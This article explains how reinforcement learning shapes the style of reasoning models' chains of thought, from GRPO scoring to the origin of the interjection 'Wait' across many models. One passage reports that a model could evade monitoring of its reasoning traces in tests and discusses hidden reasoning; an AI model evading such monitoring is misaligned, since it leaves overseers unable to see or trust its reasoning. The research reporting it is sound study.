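# Why reasoning models' chains of thought settle into one voice under reinforcement learning, and what that voice shows

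## What is a reasoning model's chain of thought, and what counts as its voice?

A large language model is a program that extends a text by computing a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picking one, adding it to the end and repeating. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its working before it answers. Researchers call that working a chain of thought, or a trace.

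Traces have a recognisable style. They tend to open in one of a few ways, break off with interjections, and go back over steps that looked finished. For example, the open model Olmo 3 writes "Wait, is that correct?" before it re-checks a step (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Inherited, Not Invented*). A marker is a recurring word or phrase like this that signals a turn in the reasoning.

Models that have gone through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct answers, often settle into one such voice. There are two accounts of what the voice shows, and it is not obvious which one the evidence favours. On the single-policy account, the voice reflects one set of dispositions that has replaced the many characters a language model can otherwise play. On the shared-register account, the model still has distinct characters, and the voice is only a way of writing that they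 share.

### One stream of text

A reasoning model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts, and that stay fixed while the model runs) to produce first the trace and then the answer. It writes both one token at a time in a single output, with no separate module for the thinking. The trace can affect the answer because all of it is part of the text the model is continuing when it writes the answer.

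*What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) shows how a model's working is separated from its answer, using gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model emits special tokens that mark structure instead of representing ordinary words. One of them introduces an "analysis" channel, where the model writes its working. It then closes that channel and opens another, labelled "final", for the answer. Software outside the model detects these tokens and sends the working and the answer to different places. DeepSeek's models mark the working with a pair of tags instead.

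The model therefore learns to separate its trace from its answer, and it can fail to keep them separate. An operator can turn thinking off in some models by writing the closing tag in advance, so that the model starts as if its reasoning were already finished. Ronacher reports that some older models, with thinking disabled, put their reasoning into a command-line tool instead. Even the amount of reasoning in gpt-oss depends on a line of plain text in its instructions, such as "Reasoning: low". None of these mechanisms requires "Wait" or any other particular phrase, so the style of the trace has to come from training.

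Earlier models would write out their steps if a user asked them to think step by step. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that such a model usually followed a single approach without checking it, whereas a reasoning model tries several approaches, verifies them and can backtrack. OpenAI's o1 first showed how much this could achieve, but OpenAI published neither its traces nor its training recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with readable traces and downloadable weights, and much of the research starts with it. Developers of closed models still mostly hide the full traces; Ronacher presumes that a simpler model redacts and summarises them before users see anything. The evidence about voice therefore comes mainly from open-weight models, and it is hard to check how far it applies to closed ones.

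### The stages of training

Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow because the Allen Institute for AI released its data and intermediate versions along with the final model. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages in order.

In **pretraining**, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, including crawled web pages and academic papers. It picks up most of its knowledge at this stage, along with the writing styles of a very large number of people.

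**Mid-training** keeps the same task but changes the data. Olmo 3's developers trained it on another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and deliberately included thinking traces. A shorter stage then trained the model to handle long documents. The result is called the base model, even though it may already have been trained on a good deal of machine-written reasoning. A habit credited to a later stage may therefore have started earlier.

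The next stage is **fine-tuning on traces**, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, each with a long trace and then an answer. Other models often write these traces. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, also went through preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other.

The last stage is **outcome-based reinforcement learning**. The model trains on solutions it samples itself, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right.

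Not every model goes through these stages in this order. DeepSeek made a first model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, a procedure now known as zero-RL. For DeepSeek-R1, according to Marjanović and colleagues, the company began by fine-tuning on a collection of traces that included R1-Zero's own, after filtering and correction by human annotators. It then applied reinforcement learning and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples. Finally, it went back to the original base model, fine-tuned it on those examples plus 200,000 others, and ran another round of reinforcement learning. Text that one model produced under reinforcement learning was thus used to train the next, and a turn of phrase can pass between models this way without being rewarded.

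To see what the reward does, suppose a model is asked to compute 17 × 24, which is 408, and samples four solutions.

| Opening of the trace | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay, so" | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| "Okay, so" | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| "First, note" | 398 | 0 | −1 |
| "We have" | 418 | 0 | −1 |

The advantage measures how much better a solution did than its group. It is the solution's reward minus the group's average (here 0.5), all divided by the group's standard deviation (here also 0.5). Training then makes the tokens of the first two solutions more probable and those of the last two less probable, within a limit on how far one update may go. If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of each failure about −0.58, so a rare success gets more weight. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero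 and the model learns nothing from the question.

This way of scoring is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. In its plain form, it gives every token of a solution the same advantage. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a 3,000-token derivation, "Let" and "=" therefore get as much credit as the step that decides the argument. In the table, "Okay, so" gets the same +1 as the multiplication, whether or not the phrase helped.

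Real runs are larger. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero sampled 16 solutions to each of 32 questions at every step, for 10,400 steps. DeepSeek gave equal weight to correct answers and use of the thinking tags, so the reward was not purely outcome-based, but again no part of it depended on the style of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, use of the word "wait" rose suddenly, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

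### Policy, entropy and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a **policy** is the full set of probabilities with which a model picks its next token, given any possible preceding text. In this technical sense, a model has exactly one policy even if it can speak as a pirate in one conversation and as a judge in another, because the probabilities depend on the preceding text. The single-policy account is the stronger claim that the same dispositions now show up regardless of the preceding text.

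**Token entropy** measures how open the choice is at one position. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for the possible next tokens, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

If a model can begin a trace only with "Okay" or "First", each with probability 0.5, the entropy of that choice is ln 2, which is about 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), or 1 bit. If "Okay" has probability 0.99 and "First" 0.01, the entropy is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.056 nats, roughly a twelfth as much. In the second case the model can still begin with "First", but it will do so in only about one trace in a hundred.

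Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed this quantity for more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B produced on AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so the next token was nearly certain. Only a fifth were above 0.672, close to the entropy of the coin toss between "Okay" and "First". The high-entropy tokens often connected one part of the reasoning to the next, and included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since". The low-entropy tokens included word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas. Much of what a reader hears as voice comes from the connecting words, where more than one next token was likely.

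Liu and colleagues point out a weakness of entropy as a measure of hesitation. Entropy can be high even when one token is the clear favourite, if the remaining probability is spread over many unlikely alternatives. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.7 and 300 others share the remaining 0.3 evenly, the entropy is about 2.3 nats, more than three times that of the coin toss. They instead use the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, which is 0 for the coin toss, 0.98 for the 99-to-1 choice and just under 0.7 in this example.

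A **KL penalty** is a brake on change. It adds a cost to training when the policy moves away from the probabilities of a reference model, typically the model as it stood when this stage of training began. The name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for each possible token multiplies the policy's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's, and adds up the results. If the reference is split evenly between "Okay" and "First" and the policy has moved to 99 to 1, the divergence is

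0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

The strength of the KL penalty depends on a coefficient. DeepSeek set it to 0.001 for R1-Zero, so this near-total shift from one opening to the other would add a penalty of about 0.0006, compared with advantages of around 1. The comparison is rough because the two terms affect the probabilities in different ways. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty never measured the full distance from the base model. According to Wang and colleagues, DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, drops the penalty. The training code that Liu and colleagues used also omits it.

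### Idiolect, register and persona

Two doctors on the same ward both write notes like "Pt comfortable, obs stable, bloods a.m.", and without the signatures no one could tell whose note was whose. But with patients, one names the worst possibility first and orders every test, while the other reassures them, waits and orders few tests.

The notes share a **register**. *Describing the situational characteristics of registers and genres* (Biber and Conrad, 2012) defines a register as a variety of language used in a particular situation, with pervasive features that serve some function there. Ward notes leave out the subject of the sentence because everyone knows who the patient is and staff have little time. A new doctor picks this up within weeks and drops it when writing to a friend.

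An **idiolect** is "the habits of expression of a single person", according to the Encyclopaedia Britannica definition that Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) quote in *Beyond "AI Language"*. They add that an idiolect grows out of a person's history with the language and stays fairly stable across topics, whereas people choose a style and can change it. Ward notes leave little room for an idiolect, but one would show if one of the doctors wrote "to be fair" in letters, emails and speeches alike.

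Rudnicka and Juzek argue that each language model has an idiolect. They gave the same essay prompts to six models and found that one used just over 1,200 contractions such as "don't" per million words, while another used more than 30,000. Earlier work by Rudnicka on texts about diabetes found a similar separation. A sample of ChatGPT's texts lay at a stylistic distance of 0.92 from the full ChatGPT set and 1.49 from Gemini's, and ChatGPT favoured "glucose" where Gemini favoured "sugar". This is decent evidence that models differ in their answers, but it doesn't show whether their traces differ too, because the essays are finished prose and Rudnicka and Juzek switched off reasoning for the one model in the newer set that they list as a reasoning model.

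The two doctors differ at the bedside in their **persona**. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) define a persona as the underlying characteristics that persist across the texts of one speaker, "such as traits, values, and style". Although style is on that list, a uniform style doesn't by definition make a uniform persona. They also say that someone may write formally at work and casually with friends and keep a single persona, because what has to stay constant is how the person responds to situations, and above all the person's values. By that test the doctors have different personas, however alike their notes are.

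A person's idiolect and persona normally belong to the same speaker, but a language model can write for many speakers with one set of weights. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a large cast of characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. Other work looks for these characters in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) places the default Assistant in a "persona space" alongside other characters, and reports a conversation with a simulated user in distress in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant's position. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) hypothesizes that a persona is a stable region of such a space, corresponding to a coherent profile of dispositions. On any of these views,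 a habit of wording can belong to the weights as a whole, and so to every character they produce, or to the Assistant alone, or to the situation of working through a problem before answering it.

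## How alike are the chains of thought?

The complaint that reasoning models all sound the same can mean three things: that one model writes in the same manner whatever the task, that models from one developer sound alike, or that all models trained with enough reinforcement learning end up with the same voice. The evidence that a single model writes the same way across tasks is fairly good, though much of it comes from DeepSeek-R1. Models that share a base model tend to resemble each other, but two models from the same developer can write very differently. Heavily trained models generally go through similar kinds of steps, but most are still easy to tell apart by their wording.

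### One model across tasks

In April 2025, several generations of models ago, Marjanović and colleagues read through R1's traces looking for recurring patterns and identified four stages. Theirs is still the fullest description of a single model's traces.

| Stage | What R1 does | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Restates the problem and names what it has to find | "I need to find ..." |
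| Bloom cycle | Breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer | "Hm, let me verify that..." |
| Reconstruction cycles | Goes back over an assumption, often many times, and sometimes reaches a new interim answer | "Wait", "Alternatively" |
| Final decision | Declares itself confident and commits to an answer | "I think I'm confident now..." |

In one example from Marjanović and colleagues, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. R1 restates the problem, halves 2 to get 1, and adds 2 and 1 to get 3. It then rechecks its interpretation of "half that much" three times, gets 3 every time, and writes that it is confident. Marjanović and colleagues call this repeated rechecking "rumination".

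On harder problems, reconsidering can make the reasoning worse. In another example, R1 has to work out how many ways eight people can sit round a table if three of them want to sit together. It first gets the correct answer, 720, by treating the three as one block, which leaves six units and 5! = 120 circular arrangements, and multiplying by the 3! = 6 orders within the block. Then it tries fixing one of the three, Pierre, in his seat with the other two on either side of him, and gets 2 × 5! = 240, which leaves out every arrangement with Pierre at the end of the trio. In its thirteenth cycle R1 still hasn't settled which answer is correct, and in the twentieth it gets a third, 480.

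Marjanović and colleagues had GPT-4o label the stages in 400 traces, then inspected the labels. The traces included 100 from each of four tasks: mathematics problems, questions with a possibly misleading passage attached, sentences that people find hard to parse, and harmful requests. R1 spent about the same time defining the problem in all four tasks, and its final decisions were also similar in length. The tasks differed mainly in how long R1 spent reconsidering. The bloom cycle was usually the longest, and later cycles tended to be shorter, except for an occasional long one in which R1 tried a new approach.

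GPT-4o worked from a list of the stages and their signs, so it was likely to find them. The lengths are better evidence, because the labelling didn't force them to match across such different tasks.

Marjanović and colleagues also measured how repetitive the traces were. One measure was the share of five-word sequences that recur within a trace. The other was the entropy of the words, scaled by the length of the text:

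H_norm = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N,

where p(w) is the share of the text that consists of the word w, and N is the total number of words. Eight different words score 1. Four words used twice each have an entropy of 2 bits, and log₂ 8 is 3, so they score 0.67. As mathematics problems got harder, R1 repeated more sequences and its vocabulary became less varied. Part of this may just be length. Harder problems tend to produce longer traces, and any long English text scores lower on the second measure because the common words keep coming back.

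R1 does not always follow the pattern. When Marjanović and colleagues asked it to draw objects or simulate physical events using text characters, it used no consistent procedure. On moral and cultural questions, it reasoned for much longer in English than in Chinese.

A model can also carry a habit into work where it seems out of place. In *Your thoughts tell who you are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked at Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, a ByteDance model whose reasoning had been fine-tuned only on code. On 20% of a set of mathematics problems, it wrote a Python function and then worked out by hand what the function would return, even when the question contained no code. Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model of the same size, reasoned with code on only 2% of the problems, all of which included code for a diagram. On most of the problems, though, Seed-Coder went about the calculation much as Qwen3-8B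 did.

### Shared developer or shared ancestry

The Seed-Coder result came from a larger comparison. Chen and colleagues collected 24,444 traces from 12 open models, on mathematics, science and code, and tested whether software could tell which of two models had written a trace. Guessing would be right half the time. They gave another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, a pair of traces on the same question, with the models' names replaced by code names, and had it list the differences. Llama then marked which of these features appeared in further traces, and a simple statistical classifier learned to predict from the marks which model had written each one. Whenever the classifier got a trace wrong, Llama proposed more features.

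The classifier was right 80–100% of the time for models that differed substantially in size, base model or speciality. It told the smallest Qwen3 model from the largest on 80–93% of traces, and did worse as the sizes got closer. It was also less accurate for models built on the same family of base models, such as QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, and a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a Qwen base model on R1's output. These two come from different companies, so the resemblance seems to depend more on the family of base models than on the developer.

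That is only a correlation, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because most of the developers don't publish their full training recipes and the models differ in several ways at once. The study's features also describe a model's approach to a problem more than its wording. For example, smaller Qwen3 models often went in circles or kept switching hypotheses. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, repeatedly checked that its answer was in the required format. Chen and colleagues connect this to its training, which rewarded a correct answer only if software could extract it.

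Closely related models still reasoned differently. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B both got about 98% of one set of code questions right, but Qwen3-14B spent more steps running through example inputs, while QwQ-32B spent more working out what each input contributed to the result.

Chains of thought can differ even between models from the same company. In tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens from OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, against 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. OpenAI reports these results in GPT-5.3-Codex's 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies the release. According to Apollo, the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and they were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning was still overwhelmingly in Latin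 script, though a count by script would miss any French or Spanish.

The change in GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was smaller. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model's traces were only slightly shorter than GPT-5 Thinking's across a large suite of tests, though they were much shorter in two groups of tests.

The style changed more visibly with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from September 2026. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares Astra's reasoning text with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Astra's was by far the most telegraphic. For example, it would add up the valence electrons in a molecule without first stating how many each element contributes, whereas Sol and Opus spelled this out. On mathematics problems, Astra got about as deep into the solution as the others, but it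 branched and backtracked much less and took about a fifth as many separate steps as Sonnet 5. Sol wrote out its intermediate calculations, which made its reasoning read more like Opus's than Astra's.

The researchers can't confirm that the text they analysed is what these closed models write before answering, but OpenAI's description is consistent with their findings. Its system card, as quoted in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, reports shorter traces and a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning".

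Terse notes do not necessarily contain hidden reasoning. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reports no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. It also reports that Astra could evade monitoring of its traces in tests, though most of those tests included instructions to do so.

The difference in style may affect how well other models can use the traces. *Capable yet Parsimonious* tested this by giving one model's reasoning, without the final answer, to another. Every recipient made good use of reasoning from Sol and Opus. Strong recipients did almost as well with Astra's, but weaker ones benefited less from it and sometimes gave a wrong answer even though the right one was in the text. This is consistent with Astra leaving out steps that weaker models need, but the traces differed in content as well as terseness, so the test doesn't isolate the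 cause.

### How readers compare the developers

People who read a lot of traces broadly agree that OpenAI's are the oddest and Claude's are the closest to ordinary prose. The oddest of all are those of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that scatters words like "overshadow" and "vantage" where they have no obvious meaning. Traces from the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi fall in between or read nearly as plainly as Claude's. The ranking doesn't seem to follow ability, since several models more capable than o3 write much more normally.

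The ranking is harder to interpret, because a developer can train a model to write readable traces. Some readers suspect that Anthropic applied reinforcement learning directly to the wording of Claude's reasoning until the Claude 4.5 models, and that even after that it began by fine-tuning new models on older models' traces. If they're right, Claude's plain style is weak evidence of what a reward for correct answers alone would produce. Outsiders don't know what pressure Google applied to Gemini's traces or xAI to Grok's.

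Open models bring a different problem, because many companies host them and some may do it badly. One experienced reader of R1 found its reasoning fluent even on long, difficult questions, and blamed faulty hosting for published examples that turned into strings of unrelated words. A researcher who had collected such examples disagreed, because he still found them after excluding hosts that ran a compressed version of the model.

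Published excerpts may also have been chosen for their oddity. Outsiders see few full traces from closed models, and a researcher who wants to show that reasoning can become strange will naturally publish a strange example. One critic guessed that readers were seeing something like the weirdest trace in a thousand, and so was reluctant to treat o3 as a typical result of reinforcement learning.

Researchers who had published traces from o3 replied with word counts. On a set of graduate-level science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text from 2017. The odd words were more common on these questions than in tests of scheming, where a reader might expect the most dramatic excerpts. The researchers added that their paper nearly always printed randomly chosen examples alongside the hand-picked ones. The critic conceded that the words were very common, but pointed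 out that other people still chose which traces he saw. He said he would learn more from seeing how o3 handled simple school arithmetic.

A count over many traces shows whether a word is common, which no number of excerpts can do. It doesn't show what a typical trace is like to read in full, or whether the same words turn up in easy, everyday tasks. Finding that out requires drawing traces at random from many kinds of task. Anyone can do this with an open model, but doing it with a closed one requires the developer's cooperation.

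### Does heavy training lead to one voice?

In July 2025, OpenAI published proofs that an experimental reasoning model had written for problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The proofs were clipped, with mostly incomplete sentences, and read as if written by someone who cared only about the argument.

Readers disagreed about whether this was simply how models write after a lot of reinforcement learning. Some thought it was, and saw the same style in reasoning excerpts OpenAI had published earlier that year. One of them said it matched traces from a company that trained models on a narrow range of tasks, but he couldn't share them, so nobody could check. Others objected that o3 had also gone through reinforcement learning but wrote its proofs quite differently. The sample trace OpenAI had published with o1 was also in complete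 sentences.

The objection about o3 was weaker than it looked, because the people who raised it had seen only o3's final answers. Developers usually train a model to make its answers presentable. The olympiad proofs were also final answers, but they came from a research prototype that may not have had this training. Without that training, the model may have written its answers in the style of its reasoning.

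The proofs may also be terse because the grader used in training happened to favour terse ones. Some readers suggested the model had learned to save tokens, which would explain short reasoning better than it explains a short final proof.

Whichever explanation is right, reinforcement learning does not always produce the clipped manner. R1 went through a great deal of it, yet in the robe problem it writes, "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems, but I'll take it slowly." R1's chatty tone may well come from the cleaned-up traces DeepSeek had fine-tuned the model on, but the later reinforcement learning did not remove it.

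Heavily trained models do share a repertoire of moves. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) sorts the sentences of traces into categories based on a theory of how people solve mathematics problems. It adds a category, "Monitor", for short markers such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let me think", which contain little or no mathematics. With a similar set of categories, *Capable yet Parsimonious* found much the same mix in Astra, Sol, Opus and Sonnet. Analysis and carrying out steps took up the largest shares in all four, and planning, exploring, verifying and monitoring came in comparable proportions, so Astra's brevity doesn't come from dropping any of these activities.

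The wording, however, differs between most models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that a classifier using only word patterns separated most models' traces almost perfectly, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00, but did no better than chance (about 0.5) at separating two halves of one model's traces. No problem appeared in both training and testing, so the classifier must have relied on habits that a model repeats across problems. One exception was Kimi-K3, whose traces the classifier partly confused with Sol's.

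A classifier can succeed on differences that a reader would hardly notice. Suppose one model writes "alternatively" 5 times per thousand words and another writes it 8 times. In traces of 5,000 words, that is about 25 uses against 40. If the uses are independent, these counts typically vary by 5 or 6 in either direction by chance, so software that only checks whether the count is below 32 will pick the right model about nine times out of ten. A person reading both traces could easily think the same model wrote them. Chen and colleagues found something similar on their hardest science and mathematics questions. Knowing which habits appeared in a trace was no longer enough to identify the model, even when the base models differed, but counting how often each habit appeared improved accuracy.

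## Where do "Wait" and the other interjections come from?

In most of the open models whose training history researchers can trace, "Wait" comes from training data that contains reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning on its own almost never introduces the word, at least in small and medium-sized models. Once a model uses it, further training may make it more frequent, barely change how often it appears, or remove it. DeepSeek's first account of R1-Zero suggested a quite different origin for the word.

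### The "aha moment"

In DeepSeek's example, an intermediate version of R1-Zero works on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and reaches an equation in x⁴. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", returns to the original equation and starts squaring again. The printed example ends before the restart leads anywhere new. *DeepSeek-R1* presents the passage as the model learning to rethink in a human-sounding tone, and as a sign that the right incentives can produce advanced problem-solving that nobody taught.

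DeepSeek also counted "wait" over the whole run. It was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. But at about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and responses got much longer. As Kou and colleagues note, DeepSeek didn't adjust its counts of reflective words for length, so some of the increase may be due to longer responses.

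### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Critics soon asked whether the model could already reflect before DeepSeek started rewarding it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the Liu team that worked on token credit) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. They used DeepSeek's own prompt format, which asks for thinking before an answer. The base model already wrote "Aha!" and proposed checking for errors. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction looks like informal writing online, the sort of text a base model learns to continue.

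To count reflection, Liu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", had a small OpenAI model read the responses, and combined the two methods to filter out mistakes. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives. Their study therefore shows that the base model could reflect and sometimes wrote "wait", but it doesn't show how often the word appeared. R1-Zero reflected more than its base model, but it also had far more room to do so, since its correct answers averaged about 5,000 characters and the base model's about 620.

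The most common reflective phrases differed between model families. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "re-examine" and "verify again", which never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses, while Llama models tended to write "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining data are the cause, which would mean that models get at least some of their reflective wording from pretraining.

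Habits from before reinforcement learning also affect how much a model gains from it. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared two small models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already checked its work and backtracked, improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B, which did neither. After training on text selected for these behaviours, Llama gained about as much from reinforcement learning as Qwen.

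A model can check its work without the usual wording, though. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes one attempt to replicate R1-Zero's training in which the model learned complex self-correction but never adopted the "Wait, wait" tone. Finding reflection in a base model therefore doesn't explain where "Wait" came from.

### One word in 120 models

To trace the word "wait", Kou and colleagues had models solve problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and counted every spelling of the word per 1,000 tokens. Their map covers 120 endpoints, meaning released or final models. They treated the word as near absent below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens, or one use in 20,000 tokens. A model that uses it 3.5 times per 1,000 tokens will write it about ten times in a 3,000-token trace.

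| How developers trained the model | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
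| Unknown starting point, because the developer released no base model | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

Across the 18 zero-RL runs, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of them. For example, the accuracy of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model built on Qwen2.5-32B, rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and the model wrote "wait" 4 times in almost 2.4 million tokens. Other interjections did not take over either. In three runs that Kou and colleagues carried out themselves, "however" made up at least 99.6% of the reflective words that opened sentences, and "hmm" and "hold on" hardly appeared.

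The gains in accuracy are less impressive than they look, because a base model can score badly when the prompt format doesn't suit it. Kou and colleagues acknowledge this for Open-Reasoner-Zero. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given the bare question, and 0.0% with DeepSeek's prompt format. But even if some of the gain comes from learning the format, most of these models ended up solving at least 70% of the problems without "Wait".

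Kou and colleagues fixed most of their counting rules in advance, but added one after seeing some early results. A released run counts only if they could reproduce at least half of its published accuracy and fewer than 20% of its responses hit the length limit. This rule makes little difference, since the result without it is 22 of 23.

Several teams trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, in different ways, which allows a fairly clean comparison. Open-Reasoner-Zero almost never writes "wait". The version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output writes it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, and QwQ-32B writes it 4.42 times. QwQ's developers used reinforcement learning, as Open-Reasoner-Zero's did, but only after an initial round of training on data they haven't published.

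These results don't establish what happened in R1-Zero. The 18 runs started from Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 models with at most 32 billion parameters, and all the training used mathematics in English. R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 685 billion parameters, and Kou and colleagues didn't measure how often it writes "wait". It may have used the word often enough for training to make it more frequent, or training at that scale may introduce words that smaller runs don't.

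### The exceptions

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the only zero-RL model that started using "wait" regularly. Its base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." With different random seeds, the rate was between 0.14 and 0.18, still well above the threshold.

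Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in this base model. Qwen's developers describe a late stage of pretraining with more reasoning and synthetic data, but they don't say whether that data included traces. With the same training recipe, the rate for the larger Qwen3-14B base ended at 0.04, just below the threshold. When Kou and colleagues applied their own recipe to the 4-billion-parameter base, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 and ended at 0.03.

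It is hard to say whether training introduced the word here or amplified a very rare use of it. A base model that writes "wait" once in 434,190 tokens will still produce it occasionally over a long run, and reinforcement learning can then reward it. The rate of 0.29 is less than a tenth of the median for models fine-tuned on traces.

One of those fine-tuned models, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, while the other 13 write it at least 0.5 times. It opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, even though Nvidia fine-tuned it on responses from a later version of DeepSeek-R1. Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's wording follows the traces it was fine-tuned on. That seems likely, but confirming it would require counting the words in those traces. Counting only "wait" can also miss a lot, since a model may have just as recognisable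 a voice without ever writing it.

### Who wrote the traces?

A model can learn to write "Wait" from the traces it is trained on. For DeepSeek-R1 and the models fine-tuned on its output, both people and reinforcement learning helped put the word in those traces.

Before DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on R1-Zero's filtered traces, human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then gave these to a language model as examples for rewriting more traces, and people checked the results. It did this mainly because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether, whereas R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* warns that these patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and don't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

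So R1's chatty manner is partly deliberate, and fine-tuning passed at least some of the wording on to other models. It isn't clear how much the rewriting affected the use of "Wait", because the annotators could have added, kept or removed it.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides whether they were trained on traces, so the intermediate versions of Olmo 3 allow a closer comparison. During pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, which included thinking traces, the rate was 4.03, and in the finished base model it was 4.94.

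These counts include uses of "wait" that don't signal a second thought. A panel of annotators judged only 2 of 27 sampled uses from pretraining to be reflective, and 15 of 27 from after mid-training. Mid-training also added new data besides the traces and raised accuracy from 0.1% to 35.7%, so the timing suggests but doesn't prove that the traces were responsible. Proving it would require training the model again without them.

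Other recent base models write the word too. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-Base and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B-Base, both pretrained partly on reasoning data, write "wait" 4.95 and 4.18 times per 1,000 tokens. The four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested write it between 0.93 and 1.96 times. The older Olmo 2 base model writes it only 0.16 times, and the versions fine-tuned from it never do. A recent base model may therefore write "Wait" after zero-RL even if that training didn't introduce the word.

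The Allen Institute also made a zero-RL version of Olmo 3, trained on mathematics. Its use of "wait" rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, then fell to 12.4 in the final version. The form of the word also changed.

| | Before zero-RL | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per 1,000 tokens | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| Uses that open a sentence | 89.6% | 89.4% |
| Uses spelled "Wait," with the comma | 88.9% | 37.5% |
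| Chains such as "Wait, wait", per 1,000 uses | 117.6 | 213.0 |
| Words in a sentence that "wait" opens | 11.8 | 6.1 |

On one problem that both versions solved, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times in 2,162 tokens and the final version wrote it 36 times in 2,764. The base model used it to question a result, while the final version also used it to restate values that were already correct, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

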